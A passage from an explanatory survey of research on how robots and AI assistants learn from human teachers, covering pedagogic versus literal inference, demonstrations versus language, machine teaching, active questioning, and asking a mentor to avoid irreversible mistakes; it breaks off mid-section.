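Wrongly assuming that a person is teaching is also hard to undo, because Bayes' rule can never raise a belief of 0. If she crosses the grass the next day, the robot has already ruled out every explanation. The opposite mistake, taking a teacher's actions literally, shrinks with more evidence. As the teacher keeps to the pavement, a literal robot lowers its belief that "grass is fine" from 1/3 to 1/5 and then to 1/9. Allowing for error helps the pedagogic robot a little. If it expects teachers to slip 5% of the time, it would put "grass is fine" at about 5% instead of 0, which is still much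 too low if nobody is teaching.

### The ranking and its limits

Milli and Dragan proved a general result about these mismatches. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the literal and pedagogic robot, and U the payoff that each pair shares. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes three steps, one for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with her.
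2. H₁ chose her behaviour to teach R₀, so she does at least as well with it as H₀ does.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with her.

The result holds for any task in which both players want the same thing. It assumes that the real person is exactly H₀ or H₁ and that each robot responds perfectly to the person it expects. Her teaching can be imperfect, as long as it leaves the pair no worse off than her ordinary behaviour would.

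Suppose that after watching her, the robot can take a shortcut across the grass or go round. The shortcut is worth 3 if the grass is fine, and going round is worth 0. The payoffs depend on how much harm the robot does by crossing grass that it should have avoided:

| Pair | Average payoff if the harm is 1 | Average payoff if the harm is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person, pedagogic robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |
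| Pedagogic person, literal robot | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Literal person, literal robot | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Literal person, pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When the harm is 3, a one-third chance that the grass is fine doesn't justify the shortcut. Both robots go round after seeing her on the pavement, so their assumptions don't affect the route.

The ranking shows that a literal robot has the better worst case. With the less helpful kind of person, it earns at least as much as a pedagogic robot does. But a designer chooses only the robot, and the two mismatches involve different people. If a fraction p of people teach, the pedagogic robot does better on average when

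p · [U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)] > (1 − p) · [U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)].

With a harm of 1, the inequality becomes 0.5p > 0.25(1 − p), so the pedagogic robot is the better choice if more than a third of people teach. Either robot can therefore be the better choice, even though the ranking always holds.

### The test on real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations. Each robot inferred from a person's path which of the eight reward functions was correct. Their pedagogic robot modelled people as balancing their own points against how much each step raised a literal learner's belief in the correct reward function.

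As the theory predicted, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that assuming people were teaching didn't help, even when they were. The pedagogic robot did better, as expected, with simulated teachers that followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers didn't match the model.

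Part of the gap arose because some people who were asked to teach behaved as if they were only doing the task. The pedagogic model was the better fit for 70% of the people asked to teach, and the literal model was the better fit for 90% of those who were not. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with the same mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in the simulation, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

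Giving the robot a model that mixes both kinds of behaviour did not make its reward inferences more accurate, even though the mixed model predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model.

### Why better prediction can mean worse inference

This seems odd, because a robot infers preferences by asking how well each one predicts what it sees. Milli and Dragan explain it with a small proof, which works for any two preferences and three actions. Here it is as nine mornings in a kitchen:

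| | Presses the coffee button | Opens the fridge | Fills the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she did on 3 coffee mornings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| What she did on 6 tea mornings | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Accurate model of a tea morning | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Inaccurate model of a tea morning | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both models predict coffee mornings correctly. The accurate model assigns the nine observed actions four times the probability that the inaccurate model does, so it is the better predictor.

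Now a robot uses each model to work out which drink she wants, starting from an even chance of coffee and tea. Under both models, the robot becomes certain when she uses the button or the kettle. When she opens the fridge, the probability of tea is 50% under the accurate model and 67% under the inaccurate one. She wanted coffee on one of the three fridge mornings and tea on the other two. The accurate model gives these true answers a combined probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125, and the inaccurate model gives them (1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148.

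The inaccurate model does better because its error cancels an error in the robot's prior, which treated tea and coffee as equally likely although she wanted tea twice as often. With the right prior, the accurate model would also have given tea a probability of 67%. More generally, inference depends on how the probability of the same action differs between preferences. A model's prediction score also improves when it correctly predicts details that don't help distinguish those preferences.

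### The case for expecting to be taught

The best argument for a pedagogic robot is that people who work with a learner have a reason to teach it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) models an assistance game in which the robot expects the person to teach and interprets their actions accordingly. Each player's behaviour is then defined in terms of the other's, and the solution is a pair of mutually consistent strategies.

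In one example, a person wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. She waits one turn instead of chopping spinach. Only a pedagogic robot works out that someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to clear up any doubt, and makes the soup. She would act the same way with either kind of robot, so the whole gain comes from how the robot interprets her waiting.

People may also teach without checking whether the robot expects it. In the cooking pilot by Malik and colleagues, many participants said they behaved the same way with the robot that expected teaching and the one that did not. One said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as she could. The pilot was small, so the evidence is weak.

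The pedagogic robot can also be the safer choice, because mistaking a literal person for a teacher can do less harm than the reverse. In the recipe simulations, when the person sometimes made errors and the robot allowed for them, mistaking a teacher for a literal person lowered success by 22 percentage points, while mistaking a literal person for a teacher lowered it by 7.5. When the person made no errors and the robot expected none, neither misreading lowered success.

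Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pedagogic robot responds more strongly to what a person does, which gives her more control over it even if its model of her is wrong. Their building blocks show how much this can matter. If the robot starts out 30% sure that she wants shape A, the pairs finish the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
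| Person who teaches | 70% | 100% |
| Person who doesn't teach | 70% | 65% |

The literal robot builds shape B whatever the person does. The pedagogic robot can build either shape, but it builds the wrong one when a literal person who wants B happens to put her block at the side. These figures are consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking, yet the pedagogic robot is the better choice if more than one person in seven teaches.

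But the figures are for people who make no errors. If the robot expects errors, a signal that contradicts a strong prior changes its belief less. Suppose the robot starts out only 10% sure of A and sees a block at the side. In the formulas of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, with the simulated learner's own β set to 1, the robot's belief in A rises to 86% if it assumes the person's β is 20, to 48% if it assumes 10, and to only 18% if it assumes 2.

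The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how closely real teachers match the model. The teachers in the coloured-tile task did not match it well enough, but they never saw how the learner reacted. A person cooking with a robot can watch it reach for the wrong ingredient and try a clearer signal. The person and the robot also have to use the same code, as with the conventions about lava. Fisac and colleagues note that people usually settle on the obvious one, and a robot would need to choose the same one.

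Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier for people to teach. A simple learner may work better because its teacher can predict what it will conclude.

### Showing and telling

The soup cook had to signal by waiting because she could not say "soup" in the game. When people can talk, they have to choose between showing and telling, which rely on different things. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) compared the two in an online game. A learner had eight seconds to steer a character around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. They could see each object's shape and colour but not its value. Circles had positive values, triangles were worth zero, and squares had negative values. Colour determined how many points a circle added or a square took away.

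A teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, some teachers sent written messages, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. The researchers also hid the shapes and colours from some teachers. The average final scores of the 164 pairs were:

| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

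Learners without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the shapes didn't help. Those teachers described locations ("top left corner is the best"), which was of little use once the objects had moved. Demonstrations were no less effective when the teacher couldn't see the shapes, because the learner could still see which ones the teacher collected.

When language worked, it was more precise than demonstrations. In half of the games, pink circles were the most valuable objects, but only learners who got messages from a teacher with the full view weighted this combination correctly. Those who watched demonstrations learned that circles were good but missed how much the colour mattered. A demonstration can leave the reason for a choice unclear, since a teacher who collects a pink circle may want it for its colour, its shape, or the combination of the two.

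Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, varied the complexity of the rule being taught. A simple rule depended on one feature, such as "blue is good", while a harder one combined features, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Among the 208 pairs who finished the first experiment, learners identified the valuable objects more accurately after messages than after demonstrations, and the gap grew as the rules became more complex. People who had watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the features from some teachers, which again made messages less effective but not demonstrations.

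Teachers found it easy to demonstrate the moderately complicated rule, but learners found it hard to learn from the demonstrations, probably because most teachers did not adapt them for teaching. In the second experiment, 75% of demonstrations simply earned the highest possible score. Although these people knew they were teaching, a literal model would describe most of what they did. A pedagogic learner would have looked for hints in their routes that they had not intended.

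In the coloured-tile task, by contrast, teachers looped and lingered. Detours carried no penalty there and could prove that a tile was safe. Teachers in this task had only eight seconds, and they could teach reasonably well just by collecting the best objects. How much a learner should expect people to signal deliberately may therefore depend on the task as well as the person.

People already share a vocabulary, which might explain language's advantage on harder lessons. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed this shared vocabulary by training pairs of neural networks that had to develop their own code. A teacher network received the value of each colour and shape, then sent a student network either two demonstrations or a message of up to ten arbitrary symbols. The student then chose among three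 objects.

Demonstrations worked better than messages in the easiest version, which had three colours and three shapes. As the researchers raised the number of each to six, demonstrations got worse and messages became the better method. The easiest version has only 36 possible ways to assign values, and the networks trained on 80% of them. Messages worked well on those assignments but poorly on new ones. With six colours and six shapes there are 518,400 assignments, so the networks had to find a code that generalised.

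Messages also remained more useful than demonstrations when the teacher knew less. With four colours and four shapes, a teacher trained on 5% of the assignments taught its student nothing by demonstration. A teacher that had the same training but wrote messages still raised its student well above chance, although it used only two different messages. These seem to have conveyed roughly which colours and shapes were better, not their exact values. The networks trained together, so each student learned its own teacher's private code. The results support the idea that a language suits complicated lessons even when teacher and student start with no shared vocabulary, but they don't show that a new learner would understand the teacher's messages.

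### Teaching a language model

A person shares a vocabulary with the language model she instructs, but she can still misjudge how it will interpret her words. *Learning by Teaching* (2025) describes a system in which computing students teach a model to solve programming problems. Students can get frustrated when instructions they consider sufficient keep producing wrong output. The system therefore requires them to add worked examples, each with an input and the correct output. Writing these also makes students think about the general problem.

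It also runs every prompt several times. If the model succeeds on some runs and fails on others, the student can attribute some of the failures to the model's variability. If it fails every time, her instructions probably need work. This reverses the usual problem in reward learning, where the learner has to decide how much of the person's behaviour is noise.

Telling a model what to do can also be efficient during training. *Programming by Backprop* (2025) studies whether a model can learn a procedure from a description in its training data, without seeing the procedure carried out. According to its subtitle, one instruction is worth 100 examples. Unlike with an instruction in a prompt, the model has to carry out the procedure later without the description in front of it.

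Some things remain easier to show than to describe. The instruction "Open the door" doesn't specify how fast, how far or with which hand. *Just Like This* (2026) proposes that agents built on language models should accept a demonstration as a form of instruction, with words to say what it applies to, and should remember it in later turns. The proposal has not yet been tested across models and tasks. In 2020, Sumers and colleagues had similarly suggested demonstrating the general behaviour first, then using language to correct the details.

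## Whether the teacher or the learner should choose the examples

Suppose an assistant holds back a woman's messages while she works and has to learn which ones she would want to see immediately. It has a backlog of 1,024 messages, ranked from most to least urgent. She wants to see every message down to and including some cut-off message, and none below it. The cut-off could be any of the 1,024 messages, so there are 1,024 possibilities.

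Suppose a person wants to see only the messages above some cut-off in a ranked list, and her assistant must work out which of 1,024 possible cut-offs she has in mind. She can teach it by labelling messages "yes" or "no". If the assistant picks messages at random, ten labels still leave about 170 possible cut-offs on average. If it always asks about the message that splits the remaining cut-offs in half, ten labels are enough to find the right one, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If she chooses the messages, two labels are enough, because she can show it the last message she wants and the one just below.

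| Who chooses the messages | Labels needed to leave about ten possible cut-offs | Labels needed to find the exact cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | about 200 on average | about 680 on average |
| The assistant | 7 | 10 |
| The woman | 2 | 2 |

Picking one cut-off out of 1,024 takes ten bits of information, and her two labels carry at most two. The rest comes from her choice of messages, since she would have shown a different pair for any other cut-off. The assistant only has to discard the cut-offs that contradict her labels, so it doesn't have to know that she is teaching.

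Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, use a similar example to argue that a learner that chooses its own questions can still be far from optimal. It can never need fewer examples than a learner with an ideal teacher, because the teacher could always present the questions the learner would have asked, with their answers.

### The teaching dimension

The *teaching dimension* of a set of rules C is the number of well-chosen examples it takes to identify the hardest rule in the set:

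TD(C) = max over c in C of min{ |E| : c is the only rule in C that fits the examples E }.

It depends on which rules the learner considers possible, as well as on the rule the teacher has in mind:

| What the assistant thinks she might want | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|
| Everything down to a cut-off | 2 |
| A band of messages with an upper and a lower limit | 4 |
| Any combination of messages | 1,024 |

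If the assistant thinks she might want a band of urgency, with an upper limit as well as a lower one, her two examples leave it unsure about the most urgent messages, which she might prefer to handle by phone. A teacher therefore has to know which rules the learner is considering, which details it can perceive, and whether it will treat her labels as certain.

Cakmak and Thomaz studied rules that require several features at once. In their experiments, people taught a learner to recognise a "house" made of two paper shapes, each with its own shape, colour and size. A house has a pink triangle on top and a square below, so three of the six features matter. If r of n features matter, the teaching dimension is min(r + 2, n + 1), and an ideal teacher proceeds as follows:

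1. She shows one house.
2. She shows another house in which every irrelevant feature is different, which rules out all of those features together.
3. She changes one relevant feature at a time and labels each result "not a house".

The teacher needs five examples to do this. A learner that starts from one house and then asks its own questions needs seven, because it has to test each of the six features separately. If it changed several at once and heard "no", it wouldn't know which change was responsible. With 20 features, three of them relevant, the teacher would still need five, but the learner would need 21.

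### The smallest set of demonstrations

In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) look for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task. The learner only needs to find a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the person's.

Each choice in a demonstration limits what the reward function could be. Suppose a woman is teaching a robot how much she dislikes people walking on her rug, and a step on bare floor costs 1. If she takes three steps around the rug instead of one step across it, a step on the rug costs at least 3. If she takes one step across it elsewhere to avoid a five-step detour, a step on the rug costs at most 5. Avoiding the rug when the other route is just as short shows only that a step on the rug costs at least 1, which the robot could already infer from the first choice.

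In general, if she takes action a in state s, then for every alternative b,

θᵀ(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

Here θ is the list of feature weights, and μ(s, a) is the list of expected feature totals from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each inequality restricts the possible weights to one side of a flat boundary. Brown and Niekum's algorithm finds all the inequalities implied by the best policy, removes the redundant ones, and lists which of the rest each possible demonstration would reveal. It then repeatedly chooses the demonstration that reveals the most inequalities not yet covered.

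This turns teaching into the *set cover* problem: covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. Finding the smallest cover is hard, but a greedy method that uses the same number of demonstrations as the smallest cover will cover at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the inequalities.

An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes chose demonstrations that shrank the volume of the remaining reward functions as much as possible. This can go wrong when two actions are equally good. Demonstrating both produces two opposite inequalities, which leave a flat slice of possible weights. A slice has no volume, so the method stops, even though many different reward functions may lie on it. Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action:

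| Method | Demonstrations | Reward lost by the learner | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, estimated from 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.54 | 31% | 9 minutes |
| Volume, estimated from 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.56 | 19% | nearly 3 hours |
| Covering the inequalities | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |

The older method used fewer demonstrations only because it stopped before it had taught the task.

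The size of the smallest teaching set is also a lower limit on the number of questions an active learner needs. If the learner could identify the right behaviour with fewer, a teacher could present those same questions and answers, so the set would not have been the smallest. But the greedy method may not find the smallest set, so the size of the set it finds is only an approximate lower limit.

Brown and Niekum used this benchmark to judge three ways of choosing questions on 100 random grids. All three did about equally well at first. Asking where the learner was least sure what the expert would do, the approach behind Active Sampling, ended up no better than asking at random. Asking where the learner risked losing the most reward came close to the benchmark, which suggests that better questions would have helped little in those grids.

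They also built a learner that assumes demonstrations are well chosen, so it favours reward functions for which they would have made a good lesson. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard learner did. But those demonstrations came from the same algorithm that the learner assumed its teacher was using. It might lose its advantage with real people, as the pedagogic robot did in the coloured-tile study.

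### When the learner cannot see what the teacher sees

All these results assume that the learner can perceive every feature the teacher cares about. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, show that demonstrations of perfect behaviour can teach the learner badly when it can't perceive all of those features.

Their example has five squares in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is on the middle square. An expert goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the two best squares. All the learner can see is that she stays away from the middle, which it could copy equally well by going to the left-hand end. She can limit the damage by moving between the middle square and its right-hand neighbour instead:

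| Demonstration | Long-run reward per step if the learner goes right | If it goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two best squares | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Between the middle square and its right-hand neighbour | 0.25 | −0.25 |

If the learner is equally likely to go either way, both lessons average zero. The cautious one merely has a better worst case.

Haug and colleagues measure the problem with the *teaching risk*,

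ρ = max{ θᵀv : Av = 0, ‖v‖ ≤ 1 }.

The matrix A converts the true features into what the learner perceives, so v is a difference that the learner cannot see. θ is scaled to have length 1. The risk is 0 if the learner misses only things that don't matter, and 1 if it misses everything that does. In the example, the risk is 1. A sensor for the right-hand end square would lower it to 0.77, and sensors for both end squares to 0.45.

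If the learner perfectly reproduces the features it can see, its true reward differs from the teacher's by at most the risk ρ times the distance between their true feature totals. Haug and colleagues found this limit very conservative in practice. Learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high, especially when later rewards counted nearly as much as early ones, because a learner could then do well by finding any good square, even a distant one.

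The proposed remedy is to teach the missing features before giving demonstrations. This might mean installing a sensor on a robot or pointing out something a human learner had overlooked. The algorithm repeatedly adds the feature that lowers the teaching risk most. In simulated grids, this worked much better than adding features at random. It worked almost as well as simulating the learner's progress with every possible feature, which took far longer and required knowing the learner's algorithm.

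The teacher in this method still has to know what the learner cannot perceive. A person may discover this only when the learner asks a question that reveals it. Cakmak (2012), in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, suggests that the learner ask about features, such as whether the colour of the top piece of a house matters. People seem to like such questions, and Georgia Tech reported that 72% of participants in one study called them the smartest.

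### When the two understand the task differently

A teacher and learner may perceive the same things but group them into different concepts. *Teaching Versus Active Learning* (Yang and Shafto, 2017) studied this in a computer simulation where the learner had to work out which of two concepts a hidden pattern came from. Each pattern had two black squares and two white ones, and the learner uncovered one square at a time. Either the learner chose the square with the highest expected information gain, or a teacher who knew the right concept chose for it.

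Some patterns belonged to both concepts, so uncovering all four squares could still leave the learner unsure. A teacher could help even then, because the learner knew she was teaching and could ask itself why she had picked that square. The results depended on whose idea of the concepts was wrong:

| Who was mistaken | How teaching compared with the learner's own choices |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Equal when the concepts shared no patterns, and up to 30% better when they shared some |
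| The learner | About equal on average |
| The teacher | Roughly 10–20% worse during learning, and up to about 10% worse at the end |

Asking was therefore moderately better when the teacher was mistaken, but on average it was not better when the learner was mistaken. In some cases with a mistaken learner, however, teaching led to a success rate of 0%, compared with more than 80% when the learner chose the examples. Teaching failed in these cases because the learner read a hint into the teacher's choice that she hadn't intended.

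In the simulation, the teacher and the learner each wrongly assumed that the other shared their concepts, and neither could discover the mistake. Real teachers can sometimes notice a puzzling answer and adjust. Yang and Shafto also found that a mistaken teacher did harm from the first square, while good teaching helped only after it. They conclude that a learner should explore before being taught rather than afterwards.

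### How often a robot should ask

People may also dislike being questioned, even when the questions are useful. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach paper-shape concepts such as "house" and "snowman" to Simon, a humanoid robot. Each person taught one concept in each of four ways. Simon asked nothing, asked after every example, asked only when the teacher said, "Simon, do you have any questions?", or asked only when the teacher's recent examples had taught it nothing new or few useful examples remained.

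Simon asked by requesting a change to the shapes on the table, for example replacing the bottom piece with a large pink circle. People were free to ignore these requests. Cakmak gives the results:

| | No questions | Every turn | Under conditions | When invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (F1 score) | 78% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| People who taught the exact concept | 6 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
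| Examples needed by those who did | 10.7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Length of the session | 6.8 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 5.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Who was in control (1 = teacher, 7 = robot) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Share of questions answered | – | 79% | 69% | 66% |

Questions made a large difference to accuracy, but the three ways of asking did not differ significantly. When people had to choose between inviting questions and letting the learner ask only under certain conditions, two thirds preferred to invite them. Constant questions made teaching easy but could also make the teacher feel unnecessary, and one person said they "turned my brain off".

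The comparison with no questions probably overstates the benefit of asking questions somewhat, because everyone taught without them first and so had practised by the time Simon began asking. The experiment also paired each way of asking with the same concept every time, and some people found certain concepts easier to teach than others.

People answered a smaller share of Simon's questions when it asked only under certain conditions than when it asked every turn, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues had expected. This was largely because more of the conditional questions were useless. Simon could change only one piece at a time, so it sometimes needed an intermediate step whose answer it already knew. People were good at spotting these steps. They answered 87% of the useful questions asked under conditions and 84% of those asked every turn.

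The preference for inviting questions may not hold when the teacher has other work to do, since she then has to keep remembering to check on the robot. Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, designed a robot for busy teachers. It asks for attention only if two conditions hold:

- The teacher has not yet approved any action in the robot's present situation more often than she has rejected it.
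- The robot has taken at least a set number of actions since it last asked.

Twelve people copied out words by hand while teaching a robot to sort cups. When the robot asked for their attention, they copied 77.5% more and gave 48.5% less feedback than with an earlier method that did not ask, and the robot performed no worse. The study shows that well-timed requests can save a teacher's time, but it provides little evidence about learning over weeks, because the robot took only twelve actions with each method and had some training beforehand.

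### What a question shows the teacher

A learner's question also gives the teacher information. Suppose the woman wants only the 100 most urgent messages, and the assistant asks about number 512. She then knows that it has no idea where the cut-off is. She would do better to show it numbers 100 and 101 than to answer "no" and wait for it to ask about number 256. If it had asked about number 98 instead, she could tell that it had nearly finished and leave it to ask the last few questions.

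In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) tested this idea with an earlier version of Simon, which asked questions by pointing, looking at a group of shapes and changing the colour of its ears. Their pilot suggested that such questions could make teaching faster and more accurate but could also give the robot too much control. Many people didn't realise that the gestures were questions. Cakmak reports that one participant felt sorry for Simon when she learned that she had ignored all its questions.

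In the larger study, teachers judged Simon's progress better when it asked questions aloud. Without questions, they thought it was 88% accurate when it was 78%, and a teacher who overestimates the learner will stop too soon. With questions, they underestimated its accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. They then kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept, giving about 20 examples and tests in a session when eight or nine examples were enough. A robot that said when it had no more questions could have saved them much of this extra time. Simon told people this only when they invited questions, and some of them mentioned it as an advantage.

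### Who should lead

The person should choose the examples when the choice depends on knowing the goal, and the learner should choose them when the choice depends on what it has not yet worked out.

The first step in teaching the house concept is to change all the irrelevant features at once, and only the teacher knows at the start which features those are. The second step is to test the other features one by one, which mainly requires keeping track of what the learner has already seen. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, found that people taught much faster when given the optimal strategy than when left to themselves, but most still lost track during the one-by-one tests. Some stopped before the learner had identified the concept, and others kept testing the learner until they found an example it was unsure about.

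Cakmak and Thomaz therefore divided the work. The teacher gave the first two examples, then pressed an "Any questions?" button until the learner had none left. Everyone in this group taught the exact concept with close to the fewest possible examples. People who had the same button but no advice about the first two examples did significantly worse. Each group had only ten people, and the concepts suited this division unusually well because the learner's questions were the ones an ideal teacher would have chosen.

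The same division helps when the teacher knows her goal only roughly. The woman may not be able to name the exact message where her interest ends, even if she can decide about any message she sees. She can show one that she clearly wants and one that she clearly doesn't. If these leave g possible cut-offs, the assistant needs log₂ g more questions, for a total of

2 + log₂ g.

If her two examples are 32 places apart, the total is seven labels instead of ten. Her examples reduce the total as long as they leave fewer than 256 possible cut-offs.

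Whether she should start also depends on her time and on how well she understands the learner. Suppose a lesson takes k examples, each costing her c_T to find, and the learner would otherwise need m questions, each costing her c_A to answer. If there is a probability q that the lesson fails and the learner has to ask all its questions anyway, she should teach first when

k · c_T < (1 − q) · m · c_A.

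If finding a good example takes her three times as long as answering a question, the message cut-off becomes 2 × 3 < 10(1 − q), so she should teach first if the lesson has less than a 40% chance of failing. If she has little idea how the assistant interprets her examples, she should let it ask first, which fits Yang and Shafto's result.

This rule assumes that somebody notices when a lesson has failed. An assistant that misunderstood her two examples could be quite certain of the wrong cut-off and so ask no more questions. She can check by asking it about a few messages, as Simon's teachers did when they asked, "Is this a house?"

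## Learning without irreversible mistakes

A user can usually redirect a delivery robot that goes to the wrong address, but a kitchen robot that serves peanuts to someone with a severe allergy may kill them. Agents that could make irreversible mistakes need a stricter standard than a low average error rate.

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster at each step. Its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to cut the risk per step to about 1 in 100,000.

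An agent can even improve steadily and still be almost certain to cause a disaster. Learning theorists usually want an agent's average regret per step to fall to zero as it gains experience. Suppose an agent's mistakes grow only with the square root of the number of steps, and each mistake has a 1% chance of being disastrous:

| Steps | Mistakes | Mistakes per step | Chance of no disaster so far |
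|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.004% |

### Speed, questions and risk

A *trap* is a state that, once entered, permanently reduces the reward an agent can earn. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two buttons. One earns the agent a reward of 1 with each press, and the other sends the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever. If the agent can't tell which button is which, no learning method can do well in both possible arrangements of the buttons. Methods that explore at random will eventually fall into every trap they come across.

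Most theoretical guarantees avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume that there are no traps, or that the agent returns to the start at regular intervals. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. By that standard, an agent stuck in the trap performs perfectly, because no action available there would earn more reward.

The alternative is to give the agent outside knowledge, for example through a mentor, a supervisor whom it can ask what to do in its present situation. Suppose a robot has a safe way to do a job, worth 1 a day. A new way is equally likely to be worth 2 a day or to wreck the robot on the first try, and the mentor knows which. Over 100 days, the robot's options are:

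| | Expected reward | Questions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the safe way | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Try the new way | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Ask the mentor first | 150 | 1 | 0% |

This is the trade-off between speed, supervision and risk. A robot can learn quickly by experimenting, but it may destroy itself. It can avoid both danger and questions by never trying anything new, but then it never improves. Asking is clearly best here because one question settles the matter, but a robot that meets thousands of new situations has to decide which ones to ask about.

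### A product instead of a sum

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model this decision in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x, such as a patient's scan, and either picks an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what she would do and that action goes ahead. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet.

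Multiplying the payoffs gives the agent's chance of getting through all T steps. Its regret is how far this falls short of the mentor's chance on the same inputs:

R = ∏ μ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − ∏ μ(xₜ, yₜ),

where π is the mentor's policy and yₜ is the agent's action at step t. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe 99% of the time and the agent does so 96% of the time, the agent's regret is 0.03.

The agent never sees any payoffs, so it can learn only from what the mentor does. This resembles real life, where people find out whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. For example, a driver who runs a red light and gets home has not learned that it was safe.

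It also needs some way to apply the mentor's choices to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call *local generalization*:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here x is the current situation and x′ is an earlier situation in which the mentor showed what to do. The left side is the change in safety from reusing the earlier lesson instead of doing what the mentor would do now. The right side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant L. If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, reusing the lesson adds at most one percentage point of risk.

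As T grows, the agent's total regret must approach zero, not just its average regret. The share of steps on which it asks for help must also approach zero.

### Why the agent cannot always succeed

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, no method can meet both requirements in every case. In the worst case, the agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor would never cause one.

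The proof divides the possible inputs, the numbers from 0 to 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, most of all in the middle. Both actions are safe at the borders, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking the local generalization condition. A question about one section therefore gives the agent no information about any other.

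Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent has to guess in them. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times. A wrong guess adds only 1 in 40,000 to the risk on average, but the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is still

(1 − 1/40,000)⁴⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 77,000.

The proof uses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of steps. If there were too few sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with a probability of at least 61%, because each mistake would be minor.

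### When asking is enough

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is not too flexible. The method of Plaut and colleagues combines a standard learning algorithm called Hedge, which keeps a weight for each candidate policy, with a rule for asking about unfamiliar situations. At each step:

1. With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor regardless of the situation, then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
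2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and considers the action that policy proposes.
3. It looks for the most similar situation on record in which the mentor took that action. If even that one is too far away, the agent asks, does what the mentor shows, and records the answer.
4. If the recorded situation is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.

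Step 3 compares only situations where the mentor took the same action, so the agent may ask about a familiar scene if the proposed action is new there.

Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how much each one can cost. For inputs with a single dimension and L = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds work out as follows:

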